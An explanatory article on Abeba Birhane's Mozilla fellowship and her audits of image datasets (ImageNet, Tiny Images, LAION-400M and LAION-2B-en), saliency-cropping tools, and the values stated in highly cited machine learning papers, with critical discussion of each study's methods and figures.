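# Abeba Birhane's Mozilla fellowship and her audits of AI training data

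## The fellowship and the audits that came before it, 2020 to early 2022

Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who works in Ireland. She is best known for dataset audits, which are outside examinations of what a training dataset contains and how its makers put it together. She has mostly audited large collections of labelled or captioned web images used to train image classifiers and image generators. In 2022 and 2023 she was a Senior Fellow in Trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. She and her co-authors finished several of the best-known audits before the fellowship began, with support from Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder, although Mozilla often gets the credit for her audits as a whole.

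### The fellowship

Mozilla announced Birhane's appointment on 1 March 2022. She was one of six people in its first cohort of Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI, a role lasting up to two years, and Mozilla gives her term as 2022–2023. The other fellows had quite different projects, including Apryl Williams's work on racial bias in dating platforms, Neema Iyer's on ways for organisations to pool and look after data, and Amber Sinha's on rules for AI transparency.

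Birhane planned to audit "canonical" datasets, the standard ones that many researchers train on, and to explore ways to remove toxic material from large datasets. She also planned to study how institutions should govern such datasets. Mozilla did not mention a stipend or any conditions on the research in its announcement.

The auditing part of this plan continued work she had begun in 2020 as a doctoral student at University College Dublin. Her main collaborator was Vinay Prabhu, then chief scientist at UnifyID, a privacy start-up in Silicon Valley.

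### ImageNet and Tiny Images, 2020

In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined two image collections that computer vision researchers had relied on for a decade or more. ImageNet has over 14 million images in 21,841 categories, and the contest that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 used a subset of about 1.2 million. 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University built, held 79.3 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels.

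Both collections used categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. WordNet includes slurs and insults, so when its nouns were used as image categories, the slurs became labels on photographs of people. Tiny Images had nearly 2,000 pictures under a single racist slur, along with labels that marked people as criminals, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*.

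For Tiny Images, the authors went through the category list and counted the images under offensive nouns. ImageNet took more work. They ran ready-made models over the contest subset to find faces, estimate age and gender, and score each picture for sexual content. One face detector found 101,070 people in 83,436 images. Another, more prone to false alarms, found 132,201. Five categories stood out for their sexual-content scores, all of them swimwear, underwear or short skirts. The authors searched these by hand and found 62 images that were pornographic, showed exposed private parts, or appeared to be voyeuristic shots taken without consent.

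Sixty-two out of 1.2 million is a very small share, but Prabhu and Birhane objected because nobody in these pictures had agreed to be in a training dataset and because of what could happen to them, not because such pictures were common. Using a commercial reverse image search engine, they identified people in the voyeuristic pictures, most of them women, including teachers and medical professionals. They withheld further details to avoid leading others to the images. They also conceded that the gender classifiers they had used were scientifically flawed, so the ImageNet census's breakdowns by sex may be unreliable.

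They asked for fairly modest changes: removing the offensive categories from Tiny Images and the offending pictures from ImageNet, and perhaps replacing the pictures with ones of people who had consented and been paid. They also suggested blurring faces and publishing a "dataset audit card" that lists a dataset's known defects.

The makers of Tiny Images, Bill Freeman and Antonio Torralba of MIT and Rob Fergus of New York University, went further. At the end of June 2020 they took the whole collection offline, apologised, and asked other researchers to delete their copies. They chose not to clean it because the collection was too big, and the pictures too small, for anyone to check by eye.

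There is strong evidence that the audit led to the withdrawal. VentureBeat reported that the three professors said the audit had brought the problem to their attention, and Prabhu and Birhane add that press coverage of their preprint came in between. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) also describes the withdrawal as a direct result of the research, though the foundation funded Birhane and had an interest in saying so. In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), Birhane also traces several later projects to the audit, including the blurring of faces in ImageNet.

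### How LAION built LAION-400M

The next audit examined a different kind of dataset, one that pairs images with text. In early 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, and DALL-E, which generates images from text. OpenAI trained both on hundreds of millions of images paired with text but did not release this data. LAION, a German non-profit that relied heavily on volunteers, set out to make an open dataset of the same kind. *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes the procedure, which ran roughly as follows.

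1. The volunteers started from Common Crawl, a non-profit's regularly updated archive of web pages. They read only the metadata files, which list the links and image tags on each page, and extracted every image that came with alt-text. Alt-text is the written description attached to an image on a web page. It exists so that screen-reader software can describe pictures to blind people, though many site owners write it to attract search engines.
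2. They downloaded each picture and threw out the pair if the text had fewer than five characters, if the file was smaller than 5 kilobytes, or if the same address and text had already come up.
3. They scored the remaining pairs with CLIP. The model converts the image into a list of numbers, u, and the text into another, v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them: u·v / (|u||v|). A higher score means a better fit. LAION kept pairs that scored at least 0.3, its similarity threshold. People had picked that value by looking at examples, and Schuhmann notes that 0.28 or 0.29 often seemed acceptable too. (LAION later used 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of its next dataset.)
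4. They used CLIP again to guess whether each image was "not safe for work" (NSFW), mainly meaning sexually explicit. The program compared the image with a list of category words, some harmless, such as "landscape", and some sexual. If the two closest words were both sexual, the image got the tag "NSFW". One sexual word out of two gave "UNSURE", and none gave "UNLIKELY". Images with either of the first two tags stayed in the dataset unless their captions or contents suggested children or animals, in which case LAION dropped them.
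5. LAION published the result as a list of 413,871,335 web addresses with their captions, scores and tags. It did not publish the pictures. Anyone who wants them has to download them from the original sites, using a tool that LAION supplied, and the copyright stays with whoever held it before.

No person looks at an ordinary image-text pair at any stage of this process. LAION did check a sample of 3,456 images by hand and found 12 that were NSFW. The automatic tagger had caught four of them and missed eight, while flagging 73 harmless images. Schuhmann nonetheless concluded that the overall rate, below 1%, was low enough "to make this not an issue". Twelve in 3,456 is 0.35%, or about 1.4 million images across the whole dataset, though with so few cases the true number could easily be 50% lower or higher. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) also gives a figure of less than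 1%, but that is the share of images the tagger flagged, so it leaves out everything the tagger missed.

### The audit of LAION-400M, October 2021

LAION had put a search page online along with the dataset. When a user typed in a word, the page returned the images that CLIP placed closest to it. Users soon noticed that harmless words brought up pornography. Within weeks, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe followed this up in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), using the version of the page that was live on 12 September 2021.

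They searched for adjectives such as "big" and "small", words such as "Asian", "Indian" and "Nigerian", words for female relatives in several languages, and the terms "Latina" and "Black woman". All of these brought up images from pornographic sites, and some of the images depicted sexual violence. In a second batch of searches, they looked at stereotypes by comparing "school girl" with "school boy", "African" with "European", and "best president" with "worst president". They judged that the results leaned towards an Anglo-centric and European view of the world. This part of the audit consists of sample screens, without any counts.

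The searches prove that the images were in the dataset but not how common they were, because the search page uses CLIP to rank all 413.9 million pairs and displays only the top few. If CLIP associates "Latina" with pornography, pornographic images will fill the page even if they are rare in the dataset. A rate of 0.35% would be more than enough to fill any page of results. Birhane and colleagues raised this problem under the heading "Search engine bias?" and ran a second test that did not depend on CLIP.

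For that test they downloaded all 32 files of captions and web addresses and extracted every caption containing one of three words: "Desi" (a term for people and things from South Asia), "Nun" and "Latina". They then checked whether the caption or the web address contained any of seven terms: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a common obscenity. If either did, they looked up the tag LAION had given to the pair.

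| Word in caption | Captions found | With a listed term | Of these, tagged "UNLIKELY" | "UNSURE" | "NSFW" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 9,327 | 2,291 | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 1,623 | 863 | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 4,013 | 5,724 | 918 |

(The tags for "Nun" and "Latina" add up to slightly less than the totals in the original as well.)

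LAION's tagger had rated 79% of the suspicious pairs for "Desi" as unlikely to be explicit. The authors took this as evidence that the tag was unreliable. They may well be right, and LAION's own hand check supports this. Another possible explanation is that the list of seven terms picked up a lot of innocent material.

The weak point is the word "hot". The authors don't specify whether this step matched whole words or fragments. If it matched fragments, "hot" would match "photo", "hotel" and "shot", and "photo" is extremely common in image addresses. "Sex" would match "Essex" and "unisex", and "rape" would match "grape" and "drape". The authors do seem to have matched the three search words as whole words, because if "Desi" had also matched "design", it would surely have turned up in far more than 34,516 of the 413.9 million captions. But they may have treated the seven terms differently,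 and a simple search inside web addresses naturally works on fragments because addresses have no spaces. Even whole-word matching would produce some false alarms, such as a shop selling an adult-size nun costume.

There is no comparison with a neutral word, such as "bicycle", to show how often the seven terms turn up by accident. The rate for "Desi" is about twice the rate for "Nun" under the same list, so the result probably isn't all noise, but the 34.1% is best read as a rough upper figure for explicit material among those captions. It is not an estimate for the whole dataset, because the three words together cover about 89,000 captions, or 0.02% of the total. Birhane and colleagues wrote that the job called for much more sophisticated techniques than string matching. Their [LAION audits of 2023 and 2024](#) replaced the word list with a trained classifier.

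The third part of the audit tested LAION's similarity threshold of 0.3. Birhane and her co-authors wrote two captions for a well-known photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP scored the caption calling her an astronaut with the American flag at 0.28, and the one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag at 0.31. The threshold would therefore remove the accurate caption and keep the demeaning one. For an official portrait of Barack Obama, a conspiracy theory about his birthplace scored above 0.3 and a plain factual caption scored below it.

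The authors wrote these captions themselves and did not find them in the dataset. The "housewife" caption also mentions the smile and the orange jumpsuit, which are both in the picture and would tend to raise the score whatever noun came with them. So the test shows that the threshold can let through a worse caption and reject a better one. It doesn't show that sexism was the reason, or how often this happened across the 413.9 million pairs.

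Birhane and her co-authors did not ask LAION to take the dataset down. They praised it for letting outsiders see what such collections contain, which nobody could do with OpenAI's, and recommended a stricter licence that would limit it to research. By then they had become sceptical of withdrawal in general. They cited work by Peng and colleagues, who found that three withdrawn image datasets, including Tiny Images, had remained available through file-sharing sites and derived datasets, and that researchers had kept using them in hundreds of papers.

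### The photo-cropping audit

Mozilla lists one more study from this period as part of the fellowship. It concerns software that crops photographs that are too tall for a social media feed. In 2018 Twitter had switched from detecting faces to predicting "saliency", or where viewers are likely to look. In September 2020 users found that when a tall image had Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, Twitter's preview kept showing McConnell. Others complained that the tool cropped pictures of women to their bodies.

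In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested both complaints on the tools of Twitter, Google and Apple. For the second, they collected 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, all in portrait orientation with company logos in the background. Twitter's tool produced a body-centred crop for 138 of them, or 41%, and the share ranged from 19% to 79% between albums. Google's tool cut off part of the face in three photographs, and Apple's in none. Apple's tool does not accept a custom crop shape, so they combined its saliency predictions with Twitter's cropping rule. The Apple result is therefore not quite what an iPhone user would have seen.

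Twitter's researchers had reached a much milder conclusion a few months earlier. Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), took 100 tall pictures of men and 100 of women and found at most three per group in which the crop missed the head. The two results are compatible because Prabhu and colleagues had chosen pictures with logos behind the subject, the kind that had drawn complaints. When they looked at where Twitter's model had focused, it was often on a logo or an accessory level with the woman's body. The 41% is a rate for red-carpet photographs, and it probably arose because the model responded more to text and logos than to bodies.

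To test the racial complaint, the authors built 3,000 artificial images in the same format as the Obama–McConnell one, with a face at each end and white space between. The faces came from the Chicago Face Database, which contains standardised portraits of volunteers who stated their own race and gender. Each of six pairings had 500 images, and four of the pairings included a Black face and a white one.

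| Pairing | Twitter (Black / white face kept) | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man, white man | 206 / 294 | 265 / 128 | 363 / 137 |
| Black man, white woman | 52 / 448 | 299 / 99 | 389 / 111 |
| Black woman, white man | 256 / 244 | 196 / 193 | 385 / 115 |
| Black woman, white woman | 91 / 409 | 209 / 180 | 396 / 104 |

Twitter's tool kept the white face in 70% of these 2,000 images, although one pairing was close to even. Google's and Apple's kept the Black face more often in every pairing, Apple's by a wide margin. (Google's figures don't add up to 500 because it sometimes cropped to the white space in the middle.)

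Later descriptions of the study don't match this. Mozilla writes that the tools "consistently favored white individuals over Black individuals", and Birhane told Computer Vision News (2022) that Apple's and Twitter's algorithms preferred white faces. Unless the labels in the published table are reversed, both statements are wrong about Apple, and Mozilla's is also wrong about Google. Birhane and her co-authors also warned against relying on the exact ratios, because they found that small changes to an image's lighting, background or proportions could transform the results. They offered the study mainly as a method for testing such tools.

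Twitter had removed automatic cropping in May 2021, and the study didn't prompt that decision. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) attributes it largely to the publicity around Twitter users' own tests.

The cropping paper is too early to have come from the fellowship. Birhane lists it among her publications in her thesis of October 2021, and Prabhu's website has a copy dated 31 December 2021, two months before Mozilla announced her appointment. The authors presented it at a conference in early 2022, and the only funder they thank is Science Foundation Ireland. The thesis also has a chapter on the values stated in influential machine learning papers. Birhane and a different group of co-authors were still preparing that study for publication when the fellowship began.

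## What influential machine learning papers say they value, 2021 to 2022

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), Birhane turned from datasets to the researchers who use them. She and five co-authors studied which qualities machine learning researchers present as good in their own papers, and how often they say anything about society. Following the philosophy of science, they define a value as a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, as speed is in an antelope. An encoded value is a property that a paper presents as desirable in the research it reports, such as performance or novelty.

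The team posted a preprint in June 2021, eight months before Mozilla announced the fellowship. They published a revised version in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. By then Birhane listed Mozilla as an affiliation alongside University College Dublin, but the only funder the team thanks for supporting her is Science Foundation Ireland. The Mozilla Foundation does not mention funding on its library page for the study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). It describes Birhane's work on datasets there, although this study didn't examine any.

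### How the team read the papers

The team took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Researchers write these papers to persuade reviewers in their own field, so the papers should reveal what authors think the field values. Citations show which papers the field took up. The final list has 47 papers from 2008 and 2009 and 53 from 2018 and 2019, with a couple of errors, such as a paper from 2010.

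The six authors did all the annotation themselves. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, over 3,500 sentences in total.

1. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, so that they would notice these if they came up.
2. They read ten randomly chosen papers and added a new label whenever a sentence praised something that wasn't on the list. They discussed each case until everyone agreed.
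3. They went through all 100 papers sentence by sentence with this list, still adding labels by consensus. The list grew to 75.
4. They merged labels that meant nearly the same thing. "Accuracy" and "state-of-the-art" went into performance, and eight labels, including "fast", "low cost" and "memory efficiency", became efficiency. They report 59 values in the end.
5. They scored each paper on two four-level scales. One measures how well the authors connect their project to a societal need, from no mention to a rigorous justification. The other measures how far they discuss possible harms, from no mention to a discussion that deepens the reader's understanding.
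6. They recorded where each paper's authors worked and who funded them.

In one annotated sentence, a paper proposes "a simple and fast algorithm SVP" for finding the simplest matrix that satisfies a set of conditions, and adds that it finds the right answer under certain assumptions. The annotators labeled the sentence with novelty, simplicity and fast. "Fast" later became part of efficiency, so this sentence is enough to count the paper among those that value efficiency and novelty. The paper got the lowest score on both scales because it mentions neither a societal need nor a possible harm. The annotators did not add "theoretical guarantees", which was also on their list, though another reader might have.

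### What the papers praise

Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of papers. Next were generalization (the claim that a method also works on other data or tasks) at 89%, building on past work at 88%, quantitative evidence at 85%, efficiency at 84% and novelty at 77%. None of the papers in the sample mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, which the team had looked for from the start.

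The preprint gave a lower performance figure, which LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) cite as 87% in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*. The figure most likely rose to 96% because labels were merged, so a paper that praised only its accuracy would now count under performance.

The scores for societal need also changed a little. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts* (2021), the preprint reported that 71% of papers didn't mention a societal need and 3% made a real attempt to link their research to one. The published version reports 68% and 4%, but the scores for individual papers in its appendix add up to the preprint's figures.

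| Connection to a societal need | Published percentages | Scores in the appendix, added up |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 68% | 71 |
| Mentioned, link not justified | 17% | 16 |
| Somewhat justified | 11% | 9 |
| Rigorously justified | 4% | 3 |

Only 15% of the papers offer any justification, according to the headline figure, which is the sum of the bottom two rows. The appendix scores would give 12%. One paper in the appendix also has a score of 0, which isn't on the scale. The team probably revised some scores and forgot to update the list.

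Only two papers, both from 2019, brought up harms. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* discusses them, and *SuperGLUE*, which introduces a set of tests for language models, mentions them briefly. The omission is most striking in papers on subjects such as face-swapping and video synthesis, where the potential for misuse was already well known.

This finding describes the field just before 2020, when NeurIPS began requiring authors to state the broader impact of their work and piloted an ethics review. The requirement may have had a limited effect. VentureBeat notes that authors tended to dwell on positive consequences and often mentioned negative ones briefly or not at all. Gupta (2021), in a summary also titled *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, adds that the papers from 2008 and 2009 came before much of the debate about AI's effects on society.

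### Ties to companies

The team counted company ties in two ways, which people who cite the study sometimes confuse. The narrower count covers papers with at least one author who worked for a company. The wider count also includes papers with company funding.

| Share of papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author at any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author at a big tech firm | 13% | 47% |
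| Any company tie, including funding | 45% | 79% |
| A big tech tie, including funding | 21% | 66% |

LaCroix and Luccioni, for example, write that 79% of the papers had authors with corporate ties. That figure covers only the papers from 2018 and 2019, and it includes papers whose only link to a company was funding.

"Big tech" here means 15 firms, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei. They also include OpenAI and DeepMind, which didn't exist in 2008, but the increase is too large for their founding to explain much of it.

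The most cited papers have company authors more often than papers in the field as a whole. Birhane and colleagues cite an automated count by Ahmed and Wahed that found company authors on 30% of ICML papers and 35% of NeurIPS papers in 2019, up from 10% at both in 2005. In Birhane and colleagues' later sample, 81% of papers had ties to universities, slightly more than had ties to companies. Of all papers with a university author, 80% had one from a top-50 institution.

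### The claim that these values centralise power

Birhane and her co-authors also argue that researchers define their main values in ways that centralise power, mostly benefiting people who are already powerful and neglecting those who are worst off. They base this argument on a close reading of how researchers use each value, because the counts alone can't support it.

Researchers usually measure performance as the share of predictions that are correct, with every example counting equally, so a group that is rare in the data has little effect on the score. If a model is right for 99% of people in a group that makes up 98% of the data, but for only half of the people in the remaining 2%, it still scores 98% overall.

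The papers also tend to measure performance on large existing datasets in which each example has one correct label. Birhane and colleagues object that this favours institutions with the money to collect and process so much data, and cite *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) for this point. Dotan is also one of the values study's six authors. None of the annotated papers discusses whether the people in such datasets had agreed to be included. The lack of consent was the main objection in Birhane's audit of ImageNet. She later used LAION's collections to test the belief that larger datasets are better.

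The last part of the argument about performance is that researchers write "success", "progress" or "improvement" when they mean higher accuracy, although a safer system, or one built with people's consent, could also count as progress. In her thesis, Birhane gives the example of emotion recognition. Someone working to make it more accurate has already accepted that a face reveals what a person feels, which she considers false, and so never questions it.

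Birhane and colleagues argue that researchers value efficiency as a way to scale up. A method that needs half the computing power lets its user train a model twice as large on the same machines. They compare this to Jevons's paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. Of the papers that value efficiency, only 15% also value "requiring few resources". Many present evidence that efficiency helps with scaling up, but none present evidence that it helps poorer communities or reduces emissions.

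The point about averages is sound and doesn't depend on how the team labelled sentences. The evidence on efficiency is weaker because the team counted "low cost", "energy efficiency", "memory efficiency" and "label efficiency" as efficiency, but kept "requires few resources" separate. Praise for a method's low cost or small memory needs would therefore count towards the 84% but not necessarily towards the 15%. Savings can also help small laboratories. According to one annotated paper, an earlier method for designing neural networks took 450 graphics processors three to four days, which very few universities could have afforded.

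It is also hard to attribute these values to the rise of big tech. Performance appears as a value in 96 of the 100 papers, so it must appear in at least 43 of the 47 older ones. Only about a fifth of those older papers had any tie to a big tech firm, which suggests that performance was already a dominant value before these companies became dominant. The team did not compare the values in papers with and without company ties, although its data would allow this.

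Birhane and colleagues are fairly careful to say only that the influence of powerful institutions is "consistent with" values that centralise power, not that one causes the other. But a claim about who benefits from research needs evidence about who uses it and how it affects people, which the text of a paper can't provide. Their close reading makes the claim plausible for some values but doesn't establish it.

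### How reliable the counts are

Two people annotated 40% of the papers, which allowed the team to check its consistency. The pairs agreed on labels 87% of the time. This sounds high, but any given paper lacks most of the 75 labels, so two annotators will agree often just by leaving the same boxes empty. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

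The agreement score is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The team got 0.45 for values per paper, which it describes as moderate. It used a "fuzzy" variant of the usual formula. If the usual formula roughly applies, and the score and the raw percentage agreement refer to the same judgements, chance alone would produce about 76% agreement, and the annotators got a little under halfway from there to complete agreement.

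The annotators agreed more on the scales, with a kappa of 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for harms, though the harms figure means little because almost every paper got the same score. They also largely agreed on how the values ranked, with 0.80 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

Some of the labels look odd. The annotators applied "generalization" to a sentence saying that a paper does not deal with test data, and "beneficence", the ethical principle of doing good, to a remark that a mathematical tool "has several benefits". Such mistakes matter because one sentence is enough to count a paper under a label. With about 35 sentences per paper, wrongly applying a label to one sentence in a hundred would give that label to about 30% of papers. The "beneficence" error at least works against the team's argument, because it makes ethical values look more common than they were.

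The performance figure is probably accurate, because researchers express this value in plain words such as "outperforms". The exact percentages for generalization and efficiency are less reliable. Birhane and colleagues accept that other people might label individual sentences differently, but expect them to reach similar conclusions about which values come up most. This seems right, given the agreement on the ranking. Gupta asked for a test with annotators from more fields, and the team has published all its annotations so that others can check them.

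The most cited papers may also not be typical of machine learning research. The team defends choosing them as purposive sampling, a standard approach in qualitative research in which researchers pick the documents likely to be most informative and study them in depth. That is a good reason to read these 100 papers closely, but it doesn't justify treating the percentages as estimates for all of machine learning. The team says in the methods section that its analysis concerns "this set of papers", but writes about the discipline as a whole in the conclusion.

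"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" also tries to extend its counts by training simple classifiers on its annotations and running them on every NeurIPS and ICML paper from 2008 to 2020. The values came out in a broadly similar order, but most of the classifiers were poor, and the paper advises readers to be "highly skeptical" of the result. The classifiers for performance worked better, and their results suggested that language about performance had gradually become more common at NeurIPS since 1987. If so, the field used to put less emphasis on performance, which supports the paper's argument that the field's priorities could be different.

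The study also doesn't compare machine learning with another field. Many of the sampled papers are mathematical, and highly cited papers in pure mathematics or theoretical physics might mention society just as rarely. Machine learning differs in how widely people use its results, which is a better reason for concern than the 68% alone.

### Reception and later work

FAccT gave the study one of its two Distinguished Paper Awards in 2022. Gupta called it a significant contribution, despite his reservations. LaCroix and Luccioni used it to argue that AI researchers should talk about whose values a system reflects instead of whether the system "is" ethical. They also suggested that conferences could give authors a list of values to choose from when submitting a paper, which would make trade-offs explicit, such as performance against accessibility.

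In the largest follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues reduced the scheme to ten values and labelled 1,032 sentences by hand. They then built word lists to detect each value automatically and ran them on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Birhane and colleagues had argued that only human readers could do this kind of work, and most of their own classifiers scored around 0.5 or less on F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. The word lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88, but ten broad values are easier to detect than dozens of narrow ones, and a fixed list can't discover new values.

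Jiang and colleagues found that computer vision researchers stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, much as in the smaller sample. But researchers in computer architecture and operating systems also stressed efficiency and performance, so these priorities are not unique to machine learning. In fields such as human-computer interaction, researchers were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention efficiency or novelty. The analysis covers only abstracts, which have little room to discuss society. The team left the connection between values and funding for future work.

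Others have since applied the approach to narrower questions. *Research Borderlands* (2025) uses the same ten values to compare how different research communities write. *Foundational values for foundation models* (Baxter and Germani, 2026) examines the values behind decisions to use or avoid large general-purpose models, called foundation models, in medical imaging.

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), which Birhane wrote with a different group, applies the same kind of analysis to papers on AI ethics. She also co-wrote a study of computer vision research and surveillance that appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

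## Does a larger dataset contain more hate? The LAION audits of 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, during Birhane's fellowship, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) released the preprint *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*. They disputed an argument common among researchers who build very large datasets, that quantity makes up for quality because the many better captions outweigh a few wrong or offensive ones. They counted hateful captions in LAION-400M and in LAION-2B-en, which is more than five times as large, and compared CLIP models trained on each dataset.

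The preprint became two papers. Alexandra Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face joined the team for the caption count, which they presented at NeurIPS as *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023). The model test became *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), presented at FAccT in June 2024, after Birhane's fellowship had ended. She still listed Mozilla as an affiliation on it, but the acknowledgements name Science Foundation Ireland as her funder.

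### Counting hateful captions

LAION distributes LAION-400M as 32 files and LAION-2B-en as 128. Birhane and colleagues drew 100,000 captions from each file and ran them through pysentimiento, a free toolkit with a classifier for detecting misogyny and racism. The classifier gives each caption three scores between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be hateful, to target a particular person or group, and to be aggressive.

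The team then calculated a Hate Content Rate (HCR), the percentage of sampled captions that score above a chosen threshold t:

HCR(t) = 100 × (captions scoring above t) / (captions sampled)

In the main version, a caption counts if any of its three scores is above 0.5.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| HCR | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292–0.304% | 0.341–0.347% |
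| Flagged captions in the sample | about 9,500 | about 44,000 |
| Implied number in the whole dataset | about 1.2 million | about 8.0 million |

The rate rose from about 3.0 captions per thousand to 3.4, a relative increase of 15% (0.344 / 0.298 = 1.15). The team reports "nearly 12%" because it chose to be cautious and compare the nearest ends of the two confidence intervals, 0.304% and 0.341%. The larger dataset also had a higher rate at every other threshold and on each of the three scores.

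(The paper gives the same two percentages for the "hateful" score alone. That would require almost every targeted or aggressive caption to be hateful as well, yet two of the five sample captions in the preprint are not. One set of figures is probably mislabelled.)

Birhane and colleagues also checked whether LAION's own filter would remove these captions. Each image in LAION-2B-en has an NSFW score from 0 to 1, and LAION suggests dropping those that score 0.5 or more. The score depends only on the image. Captions were probably hateful for 6.25% of the images above this cut-off and 0.24% of those below it.

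The team calls what the filter misses "trace amounts", which understates the finding. Together with the overall rate of 0.344%, these figures imply that the filter removes less than 2% of the images and leaves in roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women but were paired with inoffensive pictures. The team recommends filtering text and images together. It also wants dataset makers to publish the raw scores from several detectors, so that someone building a model to illustrate children's stories can filter more strictly than someone generating stock photos.

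### Is size to blame?

The samples are large enough to rule out chance as an explanation for the difference, but they can't show that dataset size caused it, because there are only two datasets and they differ in more than size.

LAION had lowered its similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28, so the larger dataset includes pairs it would previously have rejected. Birhane and colleagues mention this as "another explanatory factor". Their main hypothesis is that LAION drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl in the race to reach 5 billion pairs.

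Both explanations concern which material LAION included. Neither implies that a dataset becomes more hateful just by growing, because a random half of LAION-2B-en would have about the same HCR as the whole. LAION publishes the similarity score of every pair, so researchers could recalculate the HCR using only the pairs in LAION-2B-en that score at least 0.3. If the rate fell back to about 0.298%, the looser threshold could account for the whole increase.

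There is still a reasonable case for blaming scale. People who want many more pairs may have to lower their standards or look in worse places, and the team suspects that LAION lowered the threshold to get past 5 billion pairs. If this usually happens, larger datasets will contain more hateful content in practice. But a single comparison is weak evidence of how people usually build datasets.

The classifier is another source of doubt. One caption that it scored 0.90 for hatefulness was a partisan headline saying that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Another, at 0.97, was pornographic. The HCR counts both, so it could rise because LAION-2B-en has more pornography, more political news or more outright abuse. False alarms also matter when the rate is this low. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless caption in a thousand, those mistakes would make up a third of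 LAION-400M's HCR. They would largely cancel out in the comparison only if the two datasets contained similar kinds of text.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no research on how pysentimiento handles different varieties of English or particular topics, and they ask others to repeat the count with other classifiers. They say they sampled the captions because they lacked the computing power to process them all.

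The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that auditing one dataset is a poor substitute for auditing its successor, even when the same organisation built both from the same source. Applying the LAION-400M rate to LAION-2B-en gives at most 7.1 million flagged captions, but the sample from LAION-2B-en implies at least 7.9 million.

### Testing the models on portraits

For the second test, the team used OpenCLIP, an open-source project that offers some CLIP models in separate versions trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. They tested these versions on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which the photo-cropping audit had also used. Everyone in the portraits has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. They all consented to being in the database and were paid.

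The test works as follows.

1. The team put eight labels into the sentence "A photo of a …": human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. They added "human being" themselves and took the other seven from OpenAI's own bias test of CLIP.
2. The model calculates the cosine similarity, c, between the portrait and each sentence, just as CLIP did when LAION was filtering captions.
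3. A formula called softmax turns the eight similarities into shares that add up to 1. The share for label i is exp(100cᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(100cₖ) over all eight labels.
4. The label with the largest share counts as the model's prediction.

Multiplying by 100 magnifies small differences. If "criminal" has a similarity of 0.25 and "human being" has 0.24, "criminal" gets 2.7 times the share. The model also has to pick one of the eight labels, even if none fits well. "Human being" is the only label that is both accurate and harmless, but few people would caption a portrait that way, and the list doesn't include ordinary words such as "man" or "woman". A "criminal" result therefore shows that this label fitted slightly better than the other seven, not that the model would describe the person as a criminal without a fixed list.

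The table gives the share of portraits labelled "criminal", first for models trained on LAION-400M and then for those trained on LAION-2B-en. ViT-L-14 is the large model, with 428 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other two have about 150 million each.

| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
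| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

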